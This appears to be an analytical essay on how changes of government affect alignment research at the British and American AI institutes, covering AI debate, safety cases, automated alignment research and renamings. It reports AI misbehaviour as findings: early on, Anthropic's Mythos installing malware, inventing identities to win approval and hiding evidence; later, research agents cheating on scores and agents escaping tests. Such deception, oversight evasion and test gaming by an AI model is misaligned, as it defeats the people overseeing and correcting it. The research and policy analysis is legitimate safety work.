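# Political continuity and long-term alignment research in government

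## What alignment research is, and how governments came to do it

Alignment research is research on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and on checking that they do. On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed four guardrails for an international agreement on AI, the first of which is close to this definition. In 10 Downing Street's summary, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, it is that "AI does what we want" and that people can tell when it is going wrong and step in. The AI Security Institute, the British state body that tests advanced AI systems, had just written to Burnham that "current safety techniques have significant limitations". The Straits Times article *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* also quoted the institute's view that nobody has reliable evidence that those techniques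 will work on substantially more capable systems.

Evaluation, by contrast, means testing what an existing AI system can do and how it behaves. For example, the AI Security Institute compared the hacking abilities of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with those of the leading closed models. Two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months. Such work is complete once the researchers have run the models and compared the scores, and it goes out of date when the next model appears.

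An alignment project has no such natural end. Suppose a team wants a training method that makes a system report its own mistakes honestly, even in work that its human supervisors cannot check. The team first needs a test setting where the researchers know the right answers and the supervisors do not. It trains systems there, looks for cases where a false report earned a reward, changes the method and tries again. Then it has to repeat the process on stronger models, because a method that works on one generation may fail on the next.

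Testing and alignment research overlap, since checking is part of the definition of alignment research. Eastern Eye, in *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours*, described a test in which Mythos, a model made by the American company Anthropic, tried to install malicious software, invented false identities to get people to approve its actions, and rewrote files to hide the evidence. Nobody had specifically instructed it to do so, and the researchers stopped the exercise after about an hour. The test revealed the behaviour, but working out why training produced it, and how to train a system that does not do it, is alignment research. A body can be good at testing without attempting any of that. Ministers also see the results of testing much sooner than those of alignment research. The institute published findings on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model,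 according to a New York Times feature that The Indian Express carried as *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*.

### The founding of the two institutes

A government AI institute is a state body that tests advanced AI systems or researches their risks. Britain and the United States announced theirs within two days of each other in November 2023, both called the "AI safety institute". Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have formed similar bodies. In the spring of 2026, the British institute had roughly 100 employees, who came from the intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies.

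These institutes are not regulators. The British one does not approve or ban models, as Eastern Eye noted, and it depends on developers to give it access to their models. In September 2026, an opposition leader asked Burnham in parliament about a Financial Times story that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, LBC reported in *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*. A government spokesperson replied that the institute was still working closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release.

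The British institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a government team that had spent four months learning to test the most advanced ("frontier") AI models. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak made the taskforce permanent on 2 November 2023, as an international summit on AI safety closed at Bletchley Park. In *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the UK government gave two main reasons. First, it expected powerful new models within a year, with capabilities that people might not fully understand, and wanted tests ready before their release. Second, it did not want developers to be the only judges of their own products. The risks it listed ranged from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI completely, which it called the most unlikely but extreme case.

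The American announcement came a day earlier, on 1 November. President Joe Biden had signed an executive order on AI that week. Its purpose, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Undertake Key Responsibilities*, was to build the country's capacity to evaluate and reduce the risks of AI systems. The department placed the new institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. It asked the institute to lead the evaluation of the most advanced models and to help develop standards for safety, security and testing, according to a release that WKGC reprinted as *US establishes AI Safety Institute to lead efforts on trustworthy AI* (2023).

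Testing was the main task of both bodies from the start. The British one took up alignment research because it was concerned about loss of control and needed to address the risks found in testing. The AI Security Institute now describes its work as understanding advanced AI and developing and testing "risk mitigations".

The American body has less room for alignment research. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the centre's tasks under its current name. They are mostly evaluations, guidelines, voluntary standards and coordination with other agencies, and none is expressly research on making systems follow their developers' intentions. The centre's researchers have written about AI agents that cheat on evaluations, which interests alignment researchers, but this falls short of a standing programme to prevent cheating. It is therefore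 partly an open question whether a long American alignment programme could begin at all.

Prime Minister Sunak launched one of the two institutes, and President Biden ordered the other. Sunak also committed himself to investing in the safe development of AI for the rest of the decade, but he left office eight months later.

### Who has been in charge

Political turnover means a change of government, head of government, responsible minister or legislative majority. The table below covers the executive side for both institutes up to the start of December 2026. "Not named" means that the government did not name a director when it announced the change.

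| Date | Name | Parent department | Head of government | Responsible minister | Director |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **United Kingdom** | | | | | |
| 2 November 2023 | AI Safety Institute | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Rishi Sunak | Michelle Donelan | Not named (chair: Ian Hogarth) |
| 14 February 2025 | AI Security Institute | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Keir Starmer (from July 2024) | Peter Kyle; Liz Kendall from September 2025 | Not named (chair: Ian Hogarth) |
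| 20 July 2026 | AI Security Institute | Probably the Cabinet Office | Andy Burnham | Kanishka Narayan | Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell (in post by 30 November 2026) |
| **United States** | | | | | |
| 1 November 2023 | U.S. AI Safety Institute | Commerce (within NIST) | Joe Biden | Gina Raimondo | Elizabeth Kelly (from February 2024) |
| 3 June 2025 | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Commerce (within NIST) | Donald Trump (from January 2025) | Howard Lutnick | Not named |
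| April 2026 | CAISI | Commerce (within NIST) | Donald Trump | Howard Lutnick | Collin Burns, for some days; then Chris Fall |
| July 2026 | CAISI | Commerce (within NIST) | Donald Trump | Howard Lutnick | Arvind Raman (acting) |
| October 2026 | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | Commerce (within NIST) | Donald Trump | Howard Lutnick | Arvind Raman (acting) |

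One British entry, the department that houses the AI Security Institute, is uncertain. Burnham abolished the technology department on taking office, as The Straits Times reported in *Burnham picks Narayan as first British AI minister to attend Cabinet*, and merged most of it into the business department. The institute seems to have gone elsewhere, possibly to the Cabinet Office, which published *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) and whose spokesperson answered the questions about Anthropic. But the footer of the web page for *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) still placed the institute in the technology department.

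In Britain most of the changes have been at the top, with three prime ministers and four responsible ministers in about three years. The United States has had only two presidents and two commerce secretaries in that time, but three people led CAISI in 2026 alone. *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* (MeriTalk) dated Fall's arrival to April, a week after the press reported Burns's removal. Fall left three months later, and *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) named Raman as his temporary successor on 21 July. NIST (2026) had announced Raman's confirmation as director of the whole agency only two weeks before. In November CAISI still had no permanent head, according to *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (Associated Press, 2026).

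In November 2026, CyberScoop's *Trump picks Palantir's LoSapio to head CISA* reported that the Democrats were set to take over Congress, with Republican control of the Senate ending in January. Congress sets the powers and funding of federal bodies, so a new majority can affect a research programme even when the president and the commerce secretary stay in office.

A new leader can raise the standing of a research programme as quickly as another can end it. Burnham gave the AI minister a seat at the Cabinet table for the first time, set up a Cabinet committee on AI with himself as chair, and asked the institute to publish its warning to him. The difficulty for research that takes years is that nobody can know which kind of leader will come next.

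### Organisation, remit and programme

People who ask whether a government institute has "survived" an election may mean its organisation, its remit or one of its research programmes. The organisation is the body itself, with its staff, budget line and place in a department. The remit is the list of questions it is told or allowed to work on. A research programme is a sustained piece of work under that remit, such as the search for an honest-reporting method described above.

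The British institute's work on bias shows how an organisation can outlast a line of research. In November 2023 the government told the institute to explore risks including bias, and the plans included tools for analysing training data for bias. Fifteen months later, under a different party, the government gave the institute its present name. *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". The institute stayed in the same department under the same chair and gained a team on criminal misuse, but a researcher who had planned several years of work on biased training data could no longer do it there.

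It is unclear how much work on bias the institute had done by then. Hogarth maintained that its focus had been on security from the start, and Kyle, the technology secretary, maintained that its work would not change, so the practical loss may have been small. The study of control over AI fared better. *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, his speech on the same day, lists how AI could undermine human control among the institute's subjects. That kept alignment research in the institute's remit, though it did not guarantee the research staff or money.

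A new name is weak evidence that a centre's remit has changed. The American centre's page of November 2026 lists the same six tasks, in the same order, as the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). The main difference is that the page replaces "AI" with "SI", for super intelligence, Trump's preferred term.

The programme horizon is the time from the start of a programme to the first result that is useful on its own. An interruption is a political decision that stops the programme, redirects it or disperses its staff before that result. Insulation is any legal, financial or organisational arrangement that makes an interruption harder. For example, a programme with a four-year horizon that began on the British institute's first day would still have had almost a year to run at the start of December 2026, and would already have worked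 under all three prime ministers in the table.

Protecting a government organisation from political change may do little to protect its research programme. Early in 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, announced a bill to write the American centre into law. He said it was "unhealthy" for every new administration to create a new agency, and that the government needed a body with a long-term mission. Michael Kratsios, the White House director of science and technology policy, supported the idea, MeriTalk reported from the hearing, but he wanted the centre to concentrate on technical standards because NIST is good at them. A law that satisfied both men could keep the centre open for decades without leaving room for alignment research. There is also a democratic case for letting each government decide whether the centre does that research, since a programme that no elected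 government could redirect would be hard to correct if it turned out to be a mistake.

The question is therefore whether a research programme that needs several years of steady work can produce its first useful result inside a government AI institute while the ministers, legislators and directors above it change, and what arrangements would make that likely. This is a narrower question than whether the institutes themselves will last.

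## How long alignment research takes, and what an interruption destroys

AI debate is a well-documented case of a long alignment programme, and the AI Security Institute (AISI) chose it as the starting point for its own alignment work. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed having two AI systems argue over whether an answer is right, with a human as the judge. The judge may be unable to check the whole answer, but each debater can keep pointing out flaws in the other's argument until they disagree about something small enough for a person to check. Debate is one approach to scalable oversight, the problem of giving AI systems accurate feedback on work that people lack the skill or time to evaluate.

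### Eight years of work on debate

The mathematical result in the 2018 proposal assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) traces the work that followed. In 2020 Beth Barnes pointed out that a debater with realistic computing power could win dishonestly, using an argument whose flaw the opponent has no efficient way to find. Researchers found a partial answer to this "obfuscated arguments problem" in 2024, for a limited class of questions, and a broader one in 2025. In the method from *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), a "prover" splits a claim into smaller claims, an "estimator" gives each of them a probability, and the prover chooses which one to argue about next. The method is useful only for stable arguments, in which small errors in the parts do not overturn the whole.

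Li and colleagues illustrate stability with two AI systems, Alice and Bob. Suppose Alice claims that most papers in a field support some statistical assumption, and lists two thirds of the field's papers as supportive. If her claim is false, at most half of the papers support the assumption, so she has misreported at least a sixth of the field's papers. If Bob checks one paper at random from her list, he has at least a 1 in 4 chance of finding a false report (1/6 divided by 2/3). But if Alice lists only 50 papers out of 99, a single false report overturns her conclusion, and Bob has to check all 50. The protocol that Li and colleagues published in October 2026 lets Bob win by showing that Alice's argument is this fragile.

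Their protocol makes honesty the best strategy on every question, whereas the 2025 method did so only on average. But it covers the same class of problems, and they prove that no protocol that treats human judgement as a black box can do better. Other parts of the theory are unsettled too. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) raised the worry that honest debaters can still reveal information they should keep private through the transcript. In November, *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) proposed rebuilding the theory around how systems learn instead of assumptions about each side's computing power.

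Debate has had some practical use. Experiments gave some evidence that it helps weaker AI judges check the work of stronger models, and by 2025 developers had trained models for mathematics with a related method, in which one model criticises a proof and another criticises the criticism. This line of research therefore took about seven years to produce something useful to developers seeking better training methods. After eight years, during which Britain has had six prime ministers, it has not yet given governments good grounds for trusting a very capable system.

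### What AISI set out to show

AISI's *Our Research Agenda*, from May 2025, sets honesty as the alignment team's initial focus. A dishonest system could hide its other flaws, and an honest one could help with further alignment research without sabotaging it. The team works by writing "safety case sketches". A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. A sketch includes steps that nobody has evidence for yet, and those become the research problems.

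Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, wrote the first detailed sketch of this kind, by their own account. They imagined an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. It works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours at a time, on tasks that would take people a week or two, and the main danger is that it sabotages research by reporting false results. The developer trains it through debate and then has to show that:

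1. the training has brought the debaters close to their best possible play;
2. a system that plays this well gives wrong answers in no more than a small share of cases;
3. the share stays small once the system is in use, because the developer keeps training it;
4. errors at that rate cannot cause unacceptable harm in this setting.

The research does not have to follow the order of this argument. AISI's alignment team thought most of the open questions were modular, so different people could work on them at the same time. But the safety case needs all four claims. Buhl and colleagues did not know how to get "exploration guarantees", which are evidence that a model is not deliberately avoiding strategies that training would reward. They left the box for evidence of stability blank, and concluded that the argument "is not strong with current techniques". The agenda's alignment section sets no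 dates, but it says researchers have to deal with obfuscated arguments, stability and systematic human error before anyone can use these protocols in practice.

Some parts are useful much earlier. An experiment on human judges, such as *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), is worth having whether or not debate works. A small model that researchers have deliberately trained to avoid exploring is also useful, since others can test their countermeasures on it. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) offers a similarly modest theoretical result, that the number of bits of a debate a judge must inspect can grow as slowly as the logarithm of the size of the computation in dispute. The exploration guarantees and the complete safety case come late, and AISI's approach might have to change before then. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticised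 alignment safety cases because developers would write them after building a system, while established safety-critical industries use safety cases throughout a system's life.

Building tests of what models can do is quicker. By May 2025, eighteen months after its founding, AISI had more than 80 automated tests of hacking ability and a set of 50 tasks that test whether a model can copy itself across the internet. These figures do not show how long each test took to build, but researchers can add tests one at a time and use each as soon as it runs on a model. If a minister stops the work, the institute loses only the unfinished tests.

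Tests of alignment methods are slower, because researchers want to know whether a method will work on models that do not exist yet. One approach tests whether a non-expert with an AI assistant can match an expert, as a stand-in for people supervising a system that knows more than they do. The results may not carry over to stronger models. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four oversight games in which debate did best, but all four succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger.

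### What an interruption destroys

Published results are the least likely to be lost in an interruption. The October 2026 protocol built directly on the 2025 method behind AISI's safety case, but it came from two American universities and Google DeepMind and had no AISI author. Other people could have continued that work if AISI had closed.

Unfinished results are easier to lose. One of the main proofs for prover-estimator debate was still unpublished in May 2025, a month before the paper appeared. If a minister had stopped the work that spring, the proof might have stayed a draft, though probably only temporarily, because Jonah Brown-Cohen, who led the paper, is at Google DeepMind and could have finished it there. A project whose authors all work for the institute has no outside author who could finish the work.

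A research team also knows much that it never writes down, such as which approaches it tried and dropped, or which surprising result turned out to be a bug. AISI has said it can't publish all of its methods and objectives because its work is sensitive, so it may hold more of this knowledge than a university group. New staff can rediscover most of it, but they spend time repeating old mistakes, and the damage is worst when a whole team leaves together.

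Tools survive an interruption better if the institute has released them. AISI published an early version of ControlArena, a set of realistic environments for testing ways to restrict and monitor AI agents, so anyone can keep using it. Internal test suites need someone to maintain them, and special access to a company's models can end when the institute's relationship with the company does. A test that was hard for 2025 models may be too easy for 2027 models, so a programme that restarts after two years would have to replace some of its tools even if it had kept every file.

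Partners' trust is probably the hardest thing to recover after an interruption. AISI depends on outside researchers as well as developers, because its alignment team wants to bring in complexity theorists, game theorists and cognitive scientists who have never worked on alignment, partly through grants from its Alignment Project. A mathematician who changes fields for such a grant and then loses the funding has good reason to refuse the next offer. Even if a later minister quickly restores the budget, the mathematician may still doubt that it will last. The institutes are too new for anyone to know how long rebuilding that trust takes.

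### A simple model of interruption

As a rough model, suppose that responsible ministers change at random moments, r times a year on average, and that each change has a probability p of interrupting the programme. The chance of T years without interruption is then exp(−rpT), which falls exponentially as the programme gets longer.

In Britain, the responsible minister changed three times in the institute's first 3.1 years, so r is about 1.

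There is no comparable record for p, so the value of 0.2 used here is invented. With r = 1 and p = 0.2, a four-year programme has a 45% chance of finishing undisturbed, since exp(−0.8) is about 0.45. If it produces nothing useful before the end, it yields 45% of its full value on average. If it instead produces four equal results, one at the end of each year, and stops for good at the first interruption, its chances of reaching them are 82%, 67%, 55% and 45%, and it yields 62% of its full value on average. The table repeats the calculation for other values of p.

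| Chance that a new minister interrupts the programme (p) | Average value if everything comes after four years | Average value with four equal yearly results |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 82% | 88% |
| 0.1 | 67% | 78% |
| 0.2 | 45% | 62% |
| 0.5 | 14% | 33% |

Yearly results help more as politics becomes more disruptive. At p = 0.05 they add a few percentage points, while at p = 0.5 they more than double the average value.

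The 45% figure rests on weak inputs. With only three changes to count, a standard 95% interval for r runs from about 0.2 to 2.8 a year, and that range alone could put the figure anywhere between 10% and 85%. The probability p also depends on the subject. Under Kyle, AISI's work on bias ended but control over AI stayed in its remit, and the alignment team was still publishing in May 2026 under Kendall. For the American centre, counting one change of commerce secretary in the same period gives a 77% chance of four quiet years, but this leaves out the centre's directors, who are closer to the research and changed much more often in 2026.

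Political changes also come in clusters. In July 2026 Britain got a new prime minister, a new responsible minister and a reorganised department within days. If the average number of changes stays the same, clustering leaves longer quiet periods between clusters. This helps a programme that starts just after a change of government but hurts one that starts just before.

An interrupted programme can restart. If a four-year programme restarted from the beginning immediately after every interruption, it would always finish eventually, but would take 6.1 years on average, from the formula (exp(rpT) − 1)/(rp). If it were split into four one-year stages and an interruption destroyed only the current one, the average would be 4.4 years. Real restarts also involve a delay and the loss of people and trust described above.

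The most serious problem with the 62% figure is that it assumes research divides into equal pieces. Establishing three of the four claims in the debate safety case would not provide three quarters of the assurance. Dividing a programme may also lead researchers who must show something every year to avoid questions that cannot produce annual results. The figure is therefore optimistic for theory and more realistic for tests, datasets and experiments with human judges.

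### Does alignment research still need years?

A British parliament can last five years. If AI systems that people cannot reliably supervise arrive sooner than that, a four-year programme may finish too late even if no minister interrupts it. In the model, their arrival acts as another source of interruption. At a rate of 0.2 a year, again an invented number, they are slightly more likely than not to arrive within four years. The average value of the programme then falls from 45% to 20% if all the results come at the end, and from 62% to 41% if they come yearly.

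Short timelines therefore favour work that produces results early. One candidate is AI control, which means restricting and monitoring systems in case their aims are bad. AISI wrote in 2025 that the minimal controls then in use were arguably enough for existing models, but that it did not expect them to be enough for much more capable ones. An institute that did only this kind of work would be unprepared if dangerous systems took ten years to arrive, or if they arrived soon and overcame the controls.

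A different objection to long programmes is that AI systems can now do some of the research themselves. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* on research agents they had built from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. They asked the agents to fix ten known failures in small open models, including deception, flattery of the user and obedience to hidden instructions.

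For each failure, other agents first surveyed the literature. Five research agents then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a training method, described it in a short paper before seeing any result, and submitted its code to an automated monitor. The agent then trained the model for about 30 minutes on a single chip, and a separate program scored the outcome on three to five tests. An agent got credit only if the model improved on every test, and the program disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. The agents shared their results and could build on each other's code.

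The best methods worked on all ten failures, including on a further test the agents had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours developing an idea. They covered seven of the failures, and the agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the untreated model and a perfect score, while the human ideas closed 20%. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 for a researcher.

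The comparison favours the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledged, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a result, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The fixes also lowered scores for following instructions in all ten cases, by about 10 to 12 points in half of them. The check on general abilities missed these drops because it could detect only larger ones. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), mostly agents resubmitting the same model to try to get a higher score by chance.

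In a smaller trial, a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, worked for about 60 hours on an early version of Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% on simulated conversations that test for bad behaviour, while the released version, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. This is remarkable for so little time, although it covers only the same ten failures. A revised version of the study has a more cautious title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*.

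The agents had a score to improve because the failures were well-characterized, meaning that people had already defined each one and built tests for it. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), an AISI paper from three months earlier, argued that the most important tasks in alignment research have no such score. Somebody has to judge whether a good result on today's tests shows that a future system is safe, and people often get this wrong without noticing. AI agents may make this worse, because training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers catch and leaves those they miss. Agents built from the same model also tend to make the same errors, so ten papers that rely on one false assumption can look like ten separate pieces of evidence.

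In most sciences, later work exposes such mistakes, but in alignment research the correction might come only after a company had deployed a dangerous system. Anthropic's experience in 2026 gives this worry some support. After cybersecurity incidents involving its models, the company acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment that severe.

Bowkis and colleagues saw two main ways forward: learning to predict how training on easy tasks carries over to hard ones, and scalable oversight, including debate. Both have unsolved problems. For example, existing debate protocols have no good way to combine pieces of evidence that may share the same errors. Automated research therefore does not replace AISI's long programme, which is trying to develop the methods needed to trust the agents on the hardest questions.

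The mathematics may go faster than it used to. Experts can agree on whether a proof is correct, which makes proving theorems a suitable job for AI systems, and AISI's alignment team has turned many of its problems into questions in theoretical computer science. Experiments with people and with each new generation of models are still needed to establish whether real models and human judges satisfy the assumptions in the proofs. Several years is still a reasonable planning assumption for those experiments, but it is based on how slowly research on debate has progressed, not on a forecast. If there turns out to be less time, an interruption will do more damage, because a four-year programme that takes six years could finish too late.

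## New ministers, new names and new remits

In Britain, a minister can redirect a government institute's research without a new law. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced new priorities for it. Ten days later Kyle (2025) explained them in a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons committee that scrutinised his department. He wrote that he had instructed the institute to take a leading role in testing models from anywhere, open or closed, and that its new team on criminal misuse would work with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry.

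After such an announcement, managers have to find people for the new work. If the budget stays the same, those people come from other teams, or from posts that other teams had hoped to fill. Researchers and the universities and companies that work with the institute notice this, and stop proposing projects that no longer seem welcome. The loss of these proposals may harm a long programme more than the minister's original decision. It is also very hard to measure, because nobody records the projects that people decided not to propose.

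Ministers can make changes soon after taking office. Kyle renamed the institute after seven months in the job, and Howard Lutnick announced the American change less than four months after becoming commerce secretary. Kyle left after 14 months and his successor, Liz Kendall, after about 10. Short terms limit what any one minister can do, but successors do not necessarily undo earlier changes. Neither Kendall nor Kanishka Narayan, who took over in July 2026, brought back the old name.

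### Three renamings

The table compares the risks and tasks that each government listed before and after its change of name.

| Change | Dropped | Kept | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, February 2025: AI Safety Institute to AI Security Institute | Bias; misinformation is no longer on the list | Weapons, cyber-attacks and loss of human control | Fraud, child sexual abuse and other crime |
| United States, June 2025: AI Safety Institute to Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | "Safety" as a stated aim; work on authenticating AI-made content | Testing of advanced models, voluntary agreements with developers, guidelines and standards | Foreign AI systems, international competition, opposition to foreign regulation |
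| United States, by October 2026: CAISI to Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | Nothing | All six tasks and the same examples of risks | Nothing, apart from "SI" in place of "AI" |

UK government documents differ on whether they mention loss of control. The press release of 14 February named chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, but left out systems that escape human control, the risk that matters most for alignment research. Kyle included that risk in his Munich speech the same day and again at the end of his letter to Onwurah. In the letter, he cited the International AI Safety Report, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and wrote that danger might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. In a written statement to parliament, *AI Security Institute*,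 Kyle (2025) repeated the warning and called the institute "critical to this mission". A researcher who had seen only the press release could reasonably have thought that alignment was no longer part of the institute's work.

Kyle's assurance that the institute's work "won't change" is hard to reconcile with his own letter. In the statement to parliament, he presented the new name as a better description of what the team had "always focussed on". In the letter of the same day, he described a new instruction, a new team and subjects that the institute would leave to others. The government still paid for some work on bias, but through other programmes in his department and no longer through the institute. These included the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways of reducing discrimination by AI systems.

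The government dropped misinformation from the institute's list of concerns more quietly. It had named misinformation as one of them in 2023, but neither the press release nor Kyle's letter mentions the subject. Fortune (2025) nevertheless reported that Britain had explicitly ended the institute's work on AI-fuelled disinformation. Because the new list simply left the subject out, no minister had to defend dropping it.

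The AI Now Institute, an American research organisation often critical of large AI companies, objected on other grounds. In its response, its chief AI scientist Khlaaf (2025) welcomed signs that the British institute might investigate security weaknesses in AI models used in defence, such as the risk that an adversary could extract sensitive training data. But she warned that "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" in the name of security could clear such models for use before they were ready. She wanted evaluators to be independent of industry partnerships. Kyle had announced a government partnership with Anthropic in the same press release as the new name. A separate unit had negotiated that agreement, but the institute itself depends on Anthropic and other developers for access to their models, so her concern is fair. However, it is about the quality of testing and has little bearing on whether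 alignment research continues.

The American change of June 2025 had a sharper political tone. Lutnick had praised NIST's scientists at his confirmation hearing, but in the U.S. Department of Commerce announcement he complained of "censorship and regulations" in the guise of national security. None of the centre's six new tasks includes the word "safety". A week later Craig Burkhardt, NIST's acting director, presented the change to the agency's advisory committee. His slides (Burkhardt, 2025, in *NIST Announcements*) mostly repeat Lutnick's wording.

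Observers disagreed about how much had changed. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* reported that the centre's primary role appeared "more or less the same". In a statement that MacKenzie published for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, its president, Brad Carson, also saw a continuation of the institute's core mission. Carvao (2025), writing for Harvard's Kennedy School, saw a shift from reducing long-term risks to speed and competitiveness. FedScoop and Carson were right about testing, which went on much as before. For alignment research, Carvao's reading is more useful, because Lutnick told the centre to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", and nobody can yet demonstrate a failure that will appear only in a future system.

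The words "such as" do leave the list open, and by 2026 developers had reported incidents in which AI agents broke out of their tests, so a willing director could have argued that loss of control was demonstrable too. Another of the six tasks is to look for backdoors and "other covert, malicious behavior" in AI systems. Researchers need some of the same methods to find out whether a model is hiding its aims. But Lutnick limited this task to the systems of America's adversaries, and the models that most concern alignment researchers come largely from American companies.

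The third renaming followed from an order Trump signed on 29 September 2026, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). It requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". NIST updated its general page on AI, now called *Super intelligence* (2017), on 30 September. By 12 October the press was using the centre's new name, for example in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

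Alignment researchers usually use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any person, but the order's "SI" covers exactly what federal law already calls artificial intelligence, according to the full text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. CAISSI therefore has no new duty to study systems that surpass people, and agencies don't have to rewrite existing contracts or grants. Trump asked his science adviser to propose a new legal definition within 60 days. If Congress adopted one, the name might begin to affect CAISSI's remit.

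### What NIST told its research partners

In March 2025, three months before the first American renaming, news reports suggested that NIST had told outside scientists to abandon AI safety. The reports were about a revised agreement for members of the institute's consortium, a group of companies, universities and other organisations that advised it on measuring AI safety.

Wired's account, available as EMEA Tribune's *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*, reports that NIST removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills its agreement expected of members. NIST also removed the development of tools for tracing where content comes from and labelling synthetic content, and added a request to prioritise "reducing ideological bias". Biometric Update made a stronger claim, that NIST had instructed scientists to remove the three terms from their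 "objectives". Wired's version is probably more accurate, because it described the part of the agreement that had changed, while Biometric Update was retelling the story.

On that version, NIST stopped asking for people who knew about AI safety, but it did not forbid anyone to do alignment research. A university would then have good reason to send a researcher from another field or offer a project on another subject. This is how partners stop proposing alignment work, although there is no record of how many members changed their plans because of the new wording.

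The consortium had little to report for the next year. When NIST revived it at the end of May 2026, it dropped "safety" from the group's name as well. The National (2026) quoted NIST as saying the group would concentrate on "AI innovation and adoption", with six task groups on measurement and evaluation. According to FedScoop, membership had by then grown to about 280, from about 200 at the launch in 2024. So the agency had not driven its partners away, though membership figures reveal little about what they were working on.

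Some of the subject matter later returned under different terms. ExecutiveGov published *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* after Trump's order on vocabulary. In it, a consortium group on monitoring and containing AI agents commented on federal guidance for agents that bypass their operators' controls.

### Whether the research followed the name

British alignment research continued through the renaming. Geoffrey Irving, who led the 2018 debate proposal, had joined the institute in 2024 to direct its research. In January 2025, less than three weeks before the renaming, he and colleagues inside and outside the institute published a sketch of a safety case for AI control. In May, under the new name, the alignment team published its research agenda and a safety case sketch for debate. The institute launched the Alignment Project that summer.

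The publications from May 2025 are weak evidence that the renaming did no harm, because researchers had probably begun the work before it. The institute's May 2026 paper on automated alignment research is better evidence, because by then the security remit was 15 months old and Kyle had been gone for eight months. But if researchers gave up an idea in March 2025 because it did not sound like security, their papers would not show it.

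In the United States, the old institute's agreements with two developers came closest to providing a place for alignment research. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, from August 2024, describes agreements that would give the institute access to major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after release, and allow joint research as well as testing. The institute's head of AI safety was Paul Christiano, who had written the 2018 debate proposal with Irving and Dario Amodei. The institute therefore had the access and at least some of the expertise that an alignment programme needs. But its published work was mainly about testing and guidelines, and it did not announce an alignment agenda like the British one.

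After June 2025, the centre kept the same two partners but gave the work a new purpose. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* describes the new aim as protecting businesses from AI security risks, including hackers. Work that already had a security purpose did well. The old institute had set up TRAINS, a taskforce that brings together government departments to test AI for dangers to national security. By May 2026 it had participants from more than 10 agencies, NIST reported. In 2026 NIST also listed an evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro and a review of how organisations monitor AI systems. Under its third name, the centre asked for comments on a draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "Uplift" is the extra ability a person gains from using AI, for example in making a weapon.

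All of this is evaluation or guidance. The United States had no established alignment programme before the renaming in June 2025, and the renaming made starting one harder.

### Canada, Japan and South Korea

Britain and the United States are unusual in having renamed their institutes. Three other countries changed leaders soon after founding an AI safety institute, and all three institutes kept "safety" in their names through at least 2025.

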